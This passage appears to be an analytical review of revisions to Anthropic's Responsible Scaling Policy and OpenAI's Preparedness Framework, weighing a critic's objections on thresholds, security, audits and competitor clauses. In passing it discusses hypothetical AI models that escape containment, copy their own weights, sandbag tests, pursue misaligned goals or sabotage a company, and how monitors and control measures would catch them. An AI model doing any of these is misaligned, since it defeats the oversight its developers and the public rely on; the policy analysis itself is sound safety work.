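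| Subject | RSP 1.0 (2023) | RSP 2.0 (2024) | Change | His verdict in the review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASL-3 deployment safeguards | A list of measures | Seven criteria that Anthropic must show it meets | Weakened | OK, but fails the LeCun test |
| Containment | Theft of the model, and escape by the model | Theft and other attacks by people | Weakened | Noted, with little effect at ASL-3 |
| Exception for reckless competitors | Only in an extreme emergency | When a competitor passes a threshold without equivalent safeguards | Weakened | Idea fine, conditions need work |
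| Ability to replicate autonomously | Early signs trigger ASL-3 | Leads to more tests and preparation | Weakened | None |
| Cyber attacks | Among the dangers that could trigger ASL-3 | No threshold yet | Weakened | None |
| Finances that allow for a pause | Promised | Absent | Removed | None |
| Sixfold safety buffer | An aim | Absent | Removed | None |
| Threshold for AI research | Only in a sketch of ASL-4 | A threshold with two parts | Added | Small concerns |
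| Non-disparagement | Nothing | Limits on its use | Added | Good to have in writing, but Anthropic should not use it at all |
| Plans for future safeguards | A non-binding sketch of ASL-4 | A promise to publish plans | Added | Liked it a lot |
| Annual outside review of procedure | Nothing | Promised | Added | None |
| Approval of policy changes | By the board, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust | The same | Unchanged | None |
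| No training or deployment without adequate safeguards | Promised | Promised, with temporary substitutes allowed | Mostly unchanged | None |

### Deployment safeguards

In RSP 1.0, Anthropic listed what it would do before deploying a model dangerous enough to need ASL-3 safeguards. World-class experts would try to get information from the model that significantly enables catastrophic misuse, probably for at least many dozens of hours per topic, and would have to fail. Anthropic would keep users' inputs and the model's outputs for at least 30 days. It would tell other AI companies about incidents and vulnerabilities and fix newly discovered weaknesses promptly, for example within half the time in which someone could realistically use them to cause a catastrophe.

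In RSP 2.0, Anthropic replaced the list with seven criteria. Anthropic must make a compelling case that it has mapped out the ways an attacker could misuse the model. It must also build several layers of defence, test them by red-teaming, fix breaches quickly, and decide in advance what evidence would show that the system is operating within the accepted risk. The last two criteria cover trusted users and models running on other companies' systems. A footnote leaves open how long the red-teaming should last, how much access the attackers should have and what counts as a pass. Anthropic now keeps logs only where "necessary" and has dropped its promise to tell other companies about incidents.

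In *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, Stein-Perlman described the new standard as closer to a promise to make a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough. He had expected this change and thought it was OK because the measures are hard to choose in advance.

The texts support his claim that detail was lost, but the old list was less strict than it first appears. Anthropic only "expected" the red-teaming to take dozens of hours, and it gave "half the time" as an example.

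He did not discuss a change in what the red-teaming has to show. Under the old standard, the experts had to fail to get information that "significantly" enables catastrophic misuse. Under the new one, realistic attackers must be highly unlikely to consistently get information that "greatly" increases their ability to cause catastrophic harm, relative to other available tools. A model that gave attackers moderate help might fail the old test and pass the new one. Anthropic also doesn't rule out counting competitors' models among those "other available tools". The difficulty of choosing measures in advance is a good reason to be less specific about them, but not to require a weaker result.

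### From containment to security

In RSP 1.0, Anthropic used "containment" for the risks of merely having a powerful model. Someone might steal the model and use it to make weapons, or the model might escape while Anthropic was using it internally. The Security Standards in RSP 2.0 protect models from "malicious actors". Stein-Perlman pointed out that the new policy was "just about security", but added that the old one hadn't really dealt with escape at ASL-3 either.

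He was right about ASL-3. Anthropic had written in RSP 1.0 that an ASL-3 model was unlikely to get past even simple security measures or survive for long in the outside world, so the containment measures at that level mostly protected against theft.

The bigger loss is at the next level, ASL-4. RSP 1.0 included a sketch of this level, in which automated monitoring would look for attempts to copy the weights or interfere with training, and an alarm would trigger a shutdown procedure. Anthropic would also have to argue convincingly that its models would not try to undermine its safety measures. The sketch was an early guess and didn't bind the company, but it showed how Anthropic might deal with a model that tried to escape. RSP 2.0 omits the monitoring and shutdown procedure but keeps the idea of an argument about the models' aims.

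Stein-Perlman also claimed that, apart from a remark in brackets about autonomous replication, the new policy had nothing on self-exfiltration (a model copying its own weights outside the company's control), scheming or control. This isn't quite right, because Anthropic wrote that for models above the new AI research threshold it expected to require a "strong affirmative case" about the risk of models pursuing misaligned goals. It also said it might refine the policy in response to future risks, such as an AI system trying to subvert its operators' goals. Both passages are vague, and neither commits Anthropic to a particular safeguard, so his broader complaint that the policy had little on these dangers seems fair. He evidently knew about the first passage by March 2025, when he was sorry to see Anthropic change it.

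### The footnote about competitors

Both versions let Anthropic loosen its own rules because of what somebody else is doing, but the conditions are very different.

In RSP 1.0, Anthropic said it could imagine substantially loosening its restrictions in an extreme emergency. Its example was a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent unless someone stopped it, and where AI would help with the defence. Anthropic would loosen the restrictions only in consultation with government authorities, and would present its case publicly as far as possible.

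Under the new footnote, Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer passes, or is about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent measures, and this poses a serious risk to the world. This is because Anthropic would then be adding only a small amount of risk. It would not have to consult any government first, but it would have to acknowledge the overall level of risk, including from its own systems, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

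Stein-Perlman objected that the footnote failed to separate two situations. In one, a company stays behind the most advanced developers and lowers its safeguards to keep up. If the leaders are reckless, the extra risk from one more company may well be small. In the other, a responsible company lowers its safeguards to get ahead of a reckless one. He thought a small increase in the company's own risk was the wrong condition for lowering safeguards in that case.

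For example, suppose a reckless company has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe if it wins the race. A responsible company could win instead by dropping some precautions, with a 5% chance of causing one itself. The total risk would fall from 20% to 5%, but all of that 5% would come from the responsible company. Stein-Perlman thought a good company should accept substantial risk of its own if this minimises the total. The footnote's reasoning doesn't cover this case, because the risk the responsible company adds isn't small.

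He also wanted a company in this position to acknowledge much more loudly that it was taking huge risks, for example by saying how many deaths per year it expected to cause. He thought the figures should sound totally unacceptable, and the company should explain that it was going ahead only because inaction was even more dangerous.

He compared the new footnote with the old emergency clause, but a footnote in RSP 1.0 on how to measure a model's danger is also relevant. In it, Anthropic ruled out counting other companies' language models as part of the existing level of risk. It wanted to avoid a "race to the bottom", and wrote that it was not acceptable for its own models to pose a catastrophic risk just because others did. RSP 2.0 still measures the weapons threshold against what people could find online in 2023, so competitors' later models don't affect when the threshold is reached. But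 the new footnote lets Anthropic lower its safeguards in response to those models, which goes against the old principle.

A reasonable argument for the change is that if others have already created a danger, a company that holds back alone may give up its influence without making anyone much safer. But if three companies all have weak safeguards, each can point to the other two and argue that it adds little to the danger. Anthropic later applied the argument about holding back alone to much more of its policy in RSP 3.0.

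### Non-disparagement and published plans

RSP 1.0 had no rule about non-disparagement. In RSP 2.0, Anthropic promised not to impose non-disparagement obligations on employees, former employees or job candidates in a way that could discourage them from publicly raising safety concerns about the company. Anyone who does sign a non-disparagement clause can still raise safety concerns and tell others that the clause exists.

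Stein-Perlman thought it was "cool" that Anthropic had put its position in a formal policy, but he wished it wouldn't use non-disparagement clauses at all. The rule is an improvement because, if people can disclose a clause, outsiders can find out that a former employee might be staying silent for contractual reasons. But Anthropic can still stop someone from criticising it on subjects other than safety, and it isn't always clear what counts as a safety concern. A former employee who disapproved of the company's lobbying on AI regulation might be unsure whether that qualified and so say nothing. Anthropic kept the wording unchanged in RSP 3.0.

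His warmest praise was for Anthropic's published plans for ASL-3 deployment and security safeguards, which the company labelled non-binding. In *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, he wrote that a company that won't commit to specific measures should "totally still share" its plans. He tentatively thought the planned safeguards looked good.

In RSP 2.0, Anthropic committed to publishing its plans for safeguards and tests, and expected to update them at least every six to twelve months. Where possible, it would also describe test results that would indicate a model was no longer safe to store under ASL-2. The policy doesn't bind Anthropic to follow the plans it publishes. If it announced one set of safeguards and built another, an outsider could notice the difference but couldn't call it a broken commitment.

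In RSP 1.0, Anthropic said it would publish fuller lists of its security measures after RAND, a research organisation, released a report on protecting model weights. Stein-Perlman pointed out in the comments that the report came out in May 2024 but the lists never appeared.

### Changes he passed over

Some of the changes that he did not discuss are arguably as important as those he did.

In RSP 1.0, Anthropic promised to manage its plans and finances so that it could afford to pause training or delay a model's release for a long time. A pause could be very expensive, so a promise to pause is more believable if the company has prepared for the cost. RSP 2.0 has no such promise about finances, and the changelog doesn't mention the removal. Anthropic still promised to develop procedures for a pause, run exercises, and set expectations with "internal stakeholders" about the possibility, but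 none of this requires it to have the money.

Anthropic also removed cyber attacks from the triggers. The old definition of ASL-3 covered any ability that substantially increased the risk of deliberate catastrophe, and Anthropic named cyber attacks as one of the areas in which it would develop tests. In the new version, only weapons and AI research have thresholds. Anthropic put cyber operations on a list of abilities that "require significant investigation" and said it would continue to assess them. It explained that it could not yet tell where to set a threshold or which safeguards would be needed, partly because the same abilities might help defenders. Stein-Perlman reported the change without comment.

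RSP 2.0 made autonomous replication, where a model copies itself and acquires the resources to keep running, a "checkpoint". Under RSP 1.0, a model that passed half of a set of test tasks would have needed ASL-3 safeguards. Under RSP 2.0, success on tasks of roughly the same difficulty, which would take a human expert two to eight hours, is a sign that Anthropic should test further and "aim" to be close to ASL-3 security. Anthropic said it no longer thought abilities at this level made ASL-3 necessary, so people will see the change as a weakening only if they think its earlier judgment of the danger was better. Stein-Perlman made an incorrect claim about the old threshold in the same post and later withdrew it.

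Anthropic also removed its safety buffer. It had aimed for its tests to give a warning while a model still needed six times as much effective compute to reach the dangerous level, and it tested after every fourfold increase. A model just short of the warning level at one test could therefore have at most four times as much effective compute at the next, which would still leave it below the dangerous level by a factor of 1.5 (6 ÷ 4). Anthropic dropped the fixed buffer because it thought the science was not mature enough to determine how large a buffer should be, and replaced it with informal forecasts of how much better models would soon perform.

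A buffer is most useful when tests underestimate what a model can do, and Stein-Perlman had good grounds for doubting Anthropic's claim that its tests probably didn't. Anthropic had stated the opposite in its report on Claude 3, and on the day it published RSP 2.0 it admitted that some of its tests lacked basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step. A commenter conceded that the tests had missed a significant amount, but added that the models were far enough below the thresholds that the risk of crossing them was low, which Stein-Perlman had already accepted. Without a stated buffer, it is harder for outsiders to judge how far below a threshold a model needs to be.

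### The threshold for AI research

RSP 2.0 sets a threshold for AI that can do AI research. Anthropic worried that such a model could speed up AI development so much that safety testing would fall behind. A model reaches the threshold if it can either fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at Anthropic or cause a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress.

Anthropic defined dramatic acceleration as two years of progress, at the average rate of 2018 to early 2024, within one year. It measured progress in the effective compute of the world's most capable model, and estimated that three things had been increasing it each year:

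- the computation used for training grew by a factor of 4.2;
- better algorithms were worth a further factor of 2.8;
- improvements made after the main training, such as fine-tuning and tools, were worth a further factor of 3.

Multiplying these factors gives a normal year's increase in effective compute: 4.2 × 2.8 × 3 ≈ 35 times. Two such years give 35 × 35 = 1,225, which Anthropic stated as roughly 1,000. The threshold is therefore about a 1,000-fold increase in effective compute in a single year.

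Stein-Perlman raised some "small concerns" about this in a footnote. One was that doubling the overall rate of progress requires more than doubling the part that AI researchers influence most directly. If computation keeps growing by a factor of 4.2 a year, all the acceleration has to come from better algorithms and later improvements, which must speed up by a factor of about 2.7.

Logarithms help show where this number comes from because they turn the multiplication into addition. Algorithms and later improvements together contribute 2.8 × 3 = 8.4 a year.

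- Computation contributes ln 4.2 ≈ 1.435 a year, and everything else contributes ln 8.4 ≈ 2.128.
- Total progress is 1.435 + 2.128 = 3.563 a year, and twice that is about 7.127.
- If computation still contributes 1.435, everything else has to contribute 7.127 − 1.435 = 5.692.
- That is 5.692 ÷ 2.128 ≈ 2.7 times its old rate.

With Anthropic's rounded figure of 1,000, the answer is closer to 2.6. Computation accounts for about 40% of normal progress, so if that part doesn't change, the rest has to grow from about 60% to 160%.

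If AI only doubled the rate of progress in algorithms and later improvements, effective compute would grow by 4.2 × 8.4 × 8.4 ≈ 296 times in a year. This is well short of 1,000 and equals about 1.6 years of normal progress. AI could therefore make a very large difference to research without reaching this part of the threshold.

His other concerns were about measurement:

- Nobody can observe effective compute directly. A company has to infer it from benchmark results, which are noisy.
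- If a company waits until it has seen a thousandfold increase over the past year, progress will already be faster than that by the time it notices.
- The normal rate might now be below 35 for some tasks, because some of the trends may be slowing. He didn't know whether this was true and had asked Epoch, a research organisation that measures trends in AI.
- The factor of 3 for later improvements might be too high. Anthropic gave references for the other two factors but called this one an informal estimate.

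The last concern could change the threshold a lot. If the true factor were 2, a normal year's increase would be 4.2 × 2.8 × 2 ≈ 24 times, and two years' increase would be about 550 times. A threshold of 1,000 would then be nearly twice as high as Anthropic intended. The concern about waiting is weaker, because the policy also applies when Anthropic projects such an increase. Stein-Perlman allowed for this by saying his concerns applied only to "some versions" of the threshold.

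These problems had limited consequences under RSP 2.0, because a model that could replace an entry-level researcher would reach the threshold regardless of effective compute. They mattered more from March 2025, when Anthropic split the threshold in two and required its stricter security only for dramatic acceleration.

### RSP 2.1

Stein-Perlman called the March 2025 revision minor and discussed it in a short forum note that included both the old and new text. Anthropic had split the AI research threshold into AI R&D-4, for automating an entry-level researcher, and AI R&D-5, for dramatic acceleration. It had also added a threshold for models that substantially help moderately resourced states' weapons programmes.

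He was sad about two changes and slightly sad about a third:

| | RSP 2.0 | RSP 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Specifying the safety case for AI research | Promised, once models reach the autonomy checkpoint | Promise removed |
| What the safety case must include | "Accountability for both the reasoning and implementation" | No mention of accountability |
| Security stricter than ASL-3 | Expected for any model above the threshold, "especially" for dramatic acceleration | Required only for dramatic acceleration |

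He was right that these words had gone, but each change also had an upside. Anthropic had promised to specify the safety case later, and it partly did so in RSP 2.1. The case has to identify the most immediate risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explain how Anthropic has reduced them to acceptable levels. It should cover, as relevant, evidence about the model's abilities and alignment, and safeguards such as monitoring. For AI R&D-4, Anthropic had written "we also expect" such a case to be necessary. It changed this to "we will develop" one, which is firmer by Stein-Perlman's own standards. But the description of the safety case is still too general for an outsider to tell whether a particular one would be good enough.

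The removal of the word "accountability" is harder to assess because Anthropic had never explained what it meant. It could have meant that a named person would be responsible for the argument, or that outsiders would review it. Without the word, Anthropic has less reason to name someone or arrange an outside review.

The security change strengthened one commitment and weakened another. For a model capable of dramatic acceleration, Anthropic turned an expectation of stricter security into a requirement for at least ASL-4, which is meant to stop states from stealing the weights. For a model that can only replace an entry-level researcher, it dropped the expectation and left ASL-3 in place. Whether this was a good trade depends on how dangerous the weaker model would be in the hands of a hostile state. A state that ran many copies could do a lot of research with it, so Stein-Perlman had reason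 to regret the change.

Stein-Perlman was also confused by the threshold names, because the numbers don't match: AI R&D-4 requires ASL-3 security and AI R&D-5 requires ASL-4. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, had described the two on Twitter as "ASL-4/5 thresholds". Stein-Perlman thought Clark had misspoken, but he also wondered whether the policy itself was wrong and AI R&D-4 was supposed to require ASL-4 security. If so, the policy would have been one level weaker than Anthropic intended. RSP 2.2 came out six weeks later, and its changelog entry lists no correction.

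### The promise to define the next level

The most disputed change in RSP 2.1 was that Anthropic dropped its promise to define each safety level before it needed it. The company had made this promise in 2023 because it couldn't yet describe safeguards for models much more capable than its own. It said it would define ASL-3 straight away, ASL-4 before it trained a model that needed ASL-3, and so on.

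Anthropic weakened the promise in stages:

| Version | What Anthropic would do | When |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Define ASL-4 capabilities and the tests that give warning of them | Before first training a model that needs ASL-3 |
| 2.0 | Add the ASL-4 thresholds and test models against them | No stated date, but the tests have to come before deploying a model above an ASL-3 threshold |
| 2.1 | Add any thresholds for which the new safeguards would be insufficient | In parallel with upgrading the safeguards |

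Anthropic said in the changelog that capability thresholds don't come in discrete levels. A model might be far more dangerous in biology than in AI research, for example, so it makes little sense to wait for a complete definition of "an ASL-4 model". This is a good reason to stop defining whole levels but a weaker reason to drop the tests, since Anthropic could have promised to publish warning tests for each threshold in advance.

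In RSP 2.1, Anthropic added a replacement commitment to describe the safeguards necessary for each threshold before training or deploying a model that reaches it. This gives less notice than the 2023 promise, which required the definitions to be ready one level earlier.

A commenter on Stein-Perlman's forum post worried that a company could make a series of small changes until the rules it had promised to follow no longer applied.

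The change got press attention on 22 May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards. Obsolete, a newsletter by a freelance journalist, reported that the company had released the model without meeting a requirement it had previously promised to meet. An Anthropic spokesperson answered that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and that the October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. When asked what a commitment was worth if the company could withdraw it without public scrutiny, the spokesperson said Anthropic had a defined process for revisions that included board approval.

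After publication, Anthropic added that its current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete replied that the policy did not include the "warning sign evaluations" also promised in 2023, which would show that a model was getting close to those thresholds.

Both were partly right. By March 2025 Anthropic had thresholds connected to ASL-4, which was part of what it had promised in 2023. It had not published the tests, and RSP 2.1 left the contents of the ASL-4 standards to "a future update". But the policy in force in May 2025 no longer included the promise, so releasing Claude Opus 4 did not violate that policy. A commenter added that Anthropic had adopted ASL-3 as a precaution, without determining that the model had definitely passed the threshold. This is probably a weak defence under the 2023 text, because the promise applied once tests had triggered ASL-3, and those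 tests were meant to give a warning before a model became dangerous.

### RSP 2.2

RSP 2.2 took effect on 14 May 2025, eight days before Anthropic activated ASL-3. It changed which Anthropic employees the ASL-3 security standard has to guard against.

| | RSP 2.0 and 2.1 | RSP 2.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Insiders in scope | "Most insider risk" | "Basic" insiders, who have no access to systems that process model weights |
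| Insiders out of scope | Highly sophisticated insiders working for a state | Insiders working for a state, and "sophisticated" insiders, who have such access or can request it for a limited time |

"Sophisticated" is misleading here because Anthropic defined it by employees' access rather than their skill. An ordinary engineer who can request access for an afternoon counts as sophisticated. The main text still lists "internal employees" among the people that Anthropic must protect the weights from, and only the footnote excludes the employees with the best opportunity to steal the weights.

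Anthropic gave a separate reason for each danger. For weapons, it worried about large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. It thought this was more likely to come from a universal jailbreak, a method that reliably gets past a model's protections, than from theft. Relatively few employees could steal the model, so they did not change the risk much. For AI research, it thought the main danger was a model sabotaging the company from inside, which does not require anyone to steal it.

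Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, criticised the change on LessWrong the day after Anthropic activated ASL-3. He thought Anthropic had quietly weakened its security standard at the last minute. Outsiders didn't know what "systems that process model weights" meant or how many employees had access to them, and he guessed it could be a large share of the technical staff. Criminal hackers often break in by taking over an employee's account, so he doubted that Anthropic could be well protected against them if its standard excluded so many insiders.

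Greenblatt also disputed Anthropic's reasons. He argued that someone might steal a model for commercial purposes and that it might then spread to people who wanted weapons. A stolen model that could do AI research might also help a less careful developer catch up. He added that ASL-3 security has to be sufficient for every model between the ASL-3 and ASL-4 thresholds, including ones much more capable than Claude Opus 4. He was more sympathetic to the weaker standard for weapons than for AI research.

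His most serious concern was that Anthropic might have been violating its policy before the change. He asked why Anthropic would lower the standard just before using it if its security already met the old one. He acknowledged innocent explanations, such as temporary protections that met the old standard but were too burdensome to keep. No public evidence could settle the question, and he presented that as a reason for more outside scrutiny. He also credited Anthropic with explaining its changes and thought other companies' security commitments were worse.

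In the comments on its article, Obsolete called the insider change "a more significant walkback" than the dropped promise about ASL-4. This seems right for the immediate effects, since the new footnote reduced what Anthropic had to do for a model it was about to release.

None of this criticism came from Stein-Perlman. The closest he came to giving a view was in October 2024, when he wrote that he didn't think Anthropic's security at ASL-3 was "a huge deal". He was commenting on the earlier standard, at a time when no model needed ASL-3 and most insiders were still in scope, so we can't infer from it whether he would have agreed with Greenblatt.

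## What did it conclude about OpenAI's revision of April 2025?

Stein-Perlman thought version 2 of the Preparedness Framework (PF) was clearly better than the 2023 version but underspecified and totally inadequate. OpenAI had found a more sensible way to judge its safeguards and now considered the danger from its models inside the company, but it still hadn't said how well any safeguard had to work.

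### What OpenAI improved

Under the 2023 framework, OpenAI rated each model's risk in four categories as low, medium, high or critical. It rated each model first without safeguards and then with them, using the same tests both times, and promised to release the model only if the second rating was medium or lower.

In the AI Lab Watch review, Stein-Perlman called this approach "deeply confused". A model trained to refuse dangerous questions will refuse most of the test questions and get a low rating, but a determined user may still get the answers with a jailbreak. In the changelog for version 2, OpenAI itself called the old approach flawed.

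The new framework gives OpenAI three ways to show that its safeguards against misuse are good enough. It can show that users can't get dangerous help even with jailbreaks, that monitoring will stop them before they do too much harm, or that the people with access won't misuse the model. Stein-Perlman thought these were valid approaches. He objected to one suggested kind of evidence, the number of jailbreaks found in past deployments, because it reveals little about what a skilled team could do by repeatedly attacking a new model.

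The other big improvement was about misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. The old framework's only sentence on this required dependable evidence that a model with critical risk wouldn't start critical-risk tasks unless told to. Stein-Perlman found that sentence extremely frustrating because OpenAI hadn't explained how it would determine this. The new framework requires safeguards against misalignment before OpenAI uses certain models on a large scale internally.

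### The changes, clause by clause

The labels in the "Change" column come from comparing the two texts.

| Subject | PF beta (2023) | PF 2 (2025) | Change | His verdict in the review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned models inside the company | One sentence, on critical risk | Safeguards before large-scale internal use, clearly required only for High cyber capability | Added | Much better, but the trigger is too narrow |
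| Research categories | None | Five, including autonomy and undermining safeguards | Added, partly by demotion | Seems good |
| Competitors with weaker safeguards | Nothing | OpenAI may lower its own, on conditions | Added | Good |
| Persuasion | One of four tracked categories | Outside the framework | Removed | Seems right |
| "Unknown unknowns" | A continual search for new dangers | Absent | Removed | Good |
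| Tests on fine-tuned models | Promised | An example, for models whose weights OpenAI will release | Removed as a general promise | OpenAI had ignored it |
| Tests whenever effective compute more than doubles | Promised | Absent | Removed | None |
| Safety drills | At least yearly, as a recommendation | "Deprioritized" | Removed | None |
| Independent audit of test results | Promised | Outside evaluation if OpenAI thinks it is warranted | Weakened | Weaker but more honest |
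| Forecasting of capabilities | A main element | A few passing mentions | Weakened | The old version was better |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Tracked | A research category | Weakened | No opinion |
| Critical models | Develop further only if safeguards bring the risk down to high | Halt until OpenAI has specified a Critical standard | Reworded | OpenAI hasn't worked out its response |
| Final decisions | The CEO or a delegate, whom the board can overrule | The same | Unchanged | Expects leadership to do what it wants |

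Only some of the research categories are new. These are areas where OpenAI will study a danger but hasn't set High and Critical thresholds. "Sandbagging", where a model deliberately does badly on tests, is new, but nuclear and radiological weapons were in a tracked category in 2023, and so was a model's ability to survive and copy itself in the outside world. Stein-Perlman treated the research categories as an addition. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* (2025), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, strongly disliked the demotion of autonomy because he thought it was developing too fast.

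### "Sufficiently minimize"

Stein-Perlman's main complaint was that OpenAI didn't specify a level of assurance in its standard for High models. OpenAI promises safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

If testers attacked a safeguard for 100 hours and got through once, one company might call this a success and another a failure, and both could say they had sufficiently minimised the risk. OpenAI lists evidence it might consider, such as how much effort a successful attack takes or how quickly staff fix a known jailbreak, but it doesn't say what results would be good enough. It also uses the phrase "sufficiently minimised" for both High and Critical models, although Critical models are supposed to be far more dangerous.

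Stein-Perlman didn't mention that OpenAI promises to identify a way to measure each safeguard and "an efficacy threshold" for it. If OpenAI keeps this promise, each deployment will have a standard. But OpenAI chooses the threshold itself and doesn't specifically promise to publish it, so outsiders can't use it to check a decision. His complaint about the policy is right, even if OpenAI's staff work to a precise standard.

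Stein-Perlman found similar gaps elsewhere. A model has High biological capability if it gives "novices" with basic technical training meaningful help beyond the tools available in 2021. He pointed out that this definition could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them.

The framework also lacks a safety buffer. OpenAI wrote that it treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, but said only that it takes this uncertainty into account. Stein-Perlman answered that the tests are meant to find an upper bound, which requires a buffer.

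On security, he thought OpenAI had mostly listed principles, such as limiting employees' access to what their jobs require. He wanted it to publish the results of attempted break-ins by hired experts, report security incidents, and specify which attackers it expected to withstand.

### Safeguards against misaligned models

To show that it has dealt with misalignment, OpenAI has to establish at least one of five claims for every plausible way in which the model could cause severe harm:

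- the model can't carry out the harmful task autonomously;
- it consistently applies human values, even without instructions;
- it consistently follows instructions, and these rule out severe harm;
- people and AI monitors detect and prevent harmful actions;
- the system it runs on doesn't give it the access it would need.

Stein-Perlman thought the first claim was fine but was very concerned about the second and third. He thought OpenAI was too willing to accept good behaviour in tests as proof of alignment. He wrote that the last two could be good, but without more details he expected OpenAI's assessments to have deep flaws.

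He also objected that OpenAI had not specified how many of the claims it would need. If OpenAI relies on one claim and has a 10% chance of being wrong about it, there is a 10% chance that the protection doesn't work. If it required two such claims and its mistakes were independent, the chance of being wrong about both would be 1%. Real mistakes would probably be related, so the benefit would be smaller, but a policy that accepts one claim gives up this extra protection.

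These safeguards are clearly mandatory only for models with High cyber capability. A model that greatly speeds up AI research needs only security controls, but Stein-Perlman wanted its internal use to require safeguards against misalignment too. Mowshowitz also noticed that OpenAI said several of its categories involve this danger but required the safeguards for only one of them.

Another passage could widen the requirement. If a model can work autonomously for long periods and has High capability in any tracked category, OpenAI may require a report on misalignment. But OpenAI lists this as a "potential response", and Stein-Perlman couldn't tell whether it would even measure that kind of autonomy.

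### The promise of independent audits

In 2023 OpenAI promised that "qualified, independent third-parties" would audit its test results and the corresponding safeguards, either by reproducing the findings or by reviewing the methods.

Stein-Perlman's quotation makes this promise look stricter than it was, because it leaves out the end of the sentence. The missing words said that audits would take place on a schedule set by the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee whose members OpenAI's leadership appoints, or when OpenAI's leadership or board asked for one. OpenAI had therefore promised audits without saying when they would happen, and it could claim that none was due if nobody set a schedule or asked for an audit.

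In version 2, OpenAI replaced it with three weaker provisions:

- outsiders will evaluate a model's abilities if OpenAI decides that the deployment warrants deeper testing, and if such an evaluation is available and feasible;
- outsiders will test the safeguards if OpenAI decides that this is warranted and good testing is available;
- the Safety Advisory Group may ask independent experts for an opinion.

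OpenAI could comply with all three without involving an outsider. Outside testing also differs from an audit, which checks whether the company's own results are sound. An outside evaluator might run a few separate tests and never see how the company ran its own.

Stein-Perlman claimed in half a sentence that OpenAI had ignored its old promise of audits. OpenAI doesn't seem to have replied, and no audit of the promised kind seems to be public. Outsiders did test some of OpenAI's models, though Mowshowitz complained that they had been getting very little time to do it. But the 2023 framework dealt with outside access to models in a separate clause, so such testing wouldn't have fulfilled the promise. OpenAI might have commissioned an audit without publishing it, but the claim is probably right, since the company had sixteen months to produce one and a strong reason to mention it.

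OpenAI was more likely to keep its new promise, but calling the new text "more honest" is too generous because OpenAI didn't tell readers that it had withdrawn the earlier promise. The changelog doesn't mention audits.

OpenAI made a firmer promise about security audits. For High models, it requires outside auditors to validate its security controls regularly, and it will publish summaries. Stein-Perlman quoted this passage too but thought it gave the public little insight into the company's security.

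### Fine-tuned models and the missing changes

In the 2023 framework, OpenAI promised to test versions of its models that had no safeguards and were fine-tuned for a particular kind of misuse. Someone who steals a model can train it further, for example on texts about biological weapons, so tests of the ordinary model might underestimate what the thief could then do.

Under version 2, OpenAI tests a variant of the model that rarely refuses, using the best available supporting software. It adapts the tests to the access it expects attackers to have, and mentions fine-tuning only as an example of what it would do before releasing a model's weights. This is reasonable if the attackers are customers who can't fine-tune the model. But it doesn't cover a thief, who could, and OpenAI requires security controls for High models partly because someone might steal them.

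Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that Steven Adler complained about this removal partly because OpenAI had made it "quietly". Mowshowitz also warned readers not to rely on the changelog because it was incomplete.

The text supports both of them. The changelog has twelve entries, and the one on testing methods describes the change as providing "more detail". It doesn't mention that OpenAI had dropped a promise. OpenAI was open about some other losses, including persuasion and the safety drills, but several more are missing from the list:

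- the independent audits;
- the search for "unknown unknowns";
- a monthly report on risks to the company's leadership and board;
- the promise to test whenever effective compute more than doubled.

The last of these deserved more attention than it got. Stein-Perlman had examined Anthropic's testing interval in detail, but he didn't mention OpenAI's in this review. OpenAI's old rule required tests at every doubling of effective compute, so on paper it was stricter than Anthropic's, which required them at every fourfold increase. A 16-fold increase would have required four rounds of tests under OpenAI's rule and two under Anthropic's. Version 2 instead requires tests before each deployment it covers, and during development only if OpenAI's forecasts and threat models justify them.

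The revision gives those forecasts much less space. The stated aim of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) was to "track, evaluate, forecast, and protect against" catastrophic risks, and OpenAI planned research on how quickly dangerous abilities were growing. Stein-Perlman regretted the loss of forecasting because safeguards take time to build. He was right about the cut, but the revision still includes a useful commitment to start work on safeguards when a model "appears likely" to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal finding.

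### Persuasion and "unknown unknowns"

Stein-Perlman agreed with OpenAI's decision to drop the persuasion category. He was somewhat worried about manipulation and deception by AI systems, but much less about their ability to change people's views, which he thought had been OpenAI's focus. The category was a little broader than that, because OpenAI had included its tests for deception and social engineering (tricking people into giving away access or information). The research categories now cover parts of these subjects.

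OpenAI's reason was that persuasion didn't fit its definition of severe harm. It said it would use other policies to restrict political campaigning with its products, and would investigate influence operations after release. Several people whom Goldman and Kahn interviewed thought this was a mistake. Oren Etzioni, the former head of the Allen Institute for AI, said language models were becoming more persuasive. Courtney Radsch, a researcher on AI ethics, argued that persuasion could be especially dangerous to children and to people in authoritarian states. An AI safety researcher who asked to remain anonymous agreed with Stein-Perlman. He thought persuasion was hard to test before release and was a vaguer danger than weapons or cyber attacks.

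Mowshowitz made the best argument against the change. In 2023 OpenAI had defined critical persuasion as the ability to convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. The new framework tracks only harms that are immediate or impossible to remedy. He argued that people might be unable to stop a sufficiently persuasive AI because it would persuade them not to. This is a good reason to keep a threshold for extreme persuasion, but not necessarily for lower levels, which resemble ordinary political advertising.

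He also objected to the loss of "unknown unknowns" because he thought OpenAI should treat them as a danger without having to identify them first. But the 2023 text didn't require that. OpenAI had promised to keep looking for new dangers and to add categories when it found them, and the "unknown unknowns" category had no tests or thresholds of its own. OpenAI still promises to review its categories periodically, so the main loss is the promise of an active search. OpenAI now tracks a danger only if it can be measured, which is a bigger obstacle to dealing with unfamiliar dangers.

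### Lowering safeguards because of a competitor

In a new section on marginal risk, OpenAI wrote that it might lower its safeguards if another company developed or released a High or Critical model without comparable ones. It would have to confirm this rigorously and meet three conditions:

- the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change;
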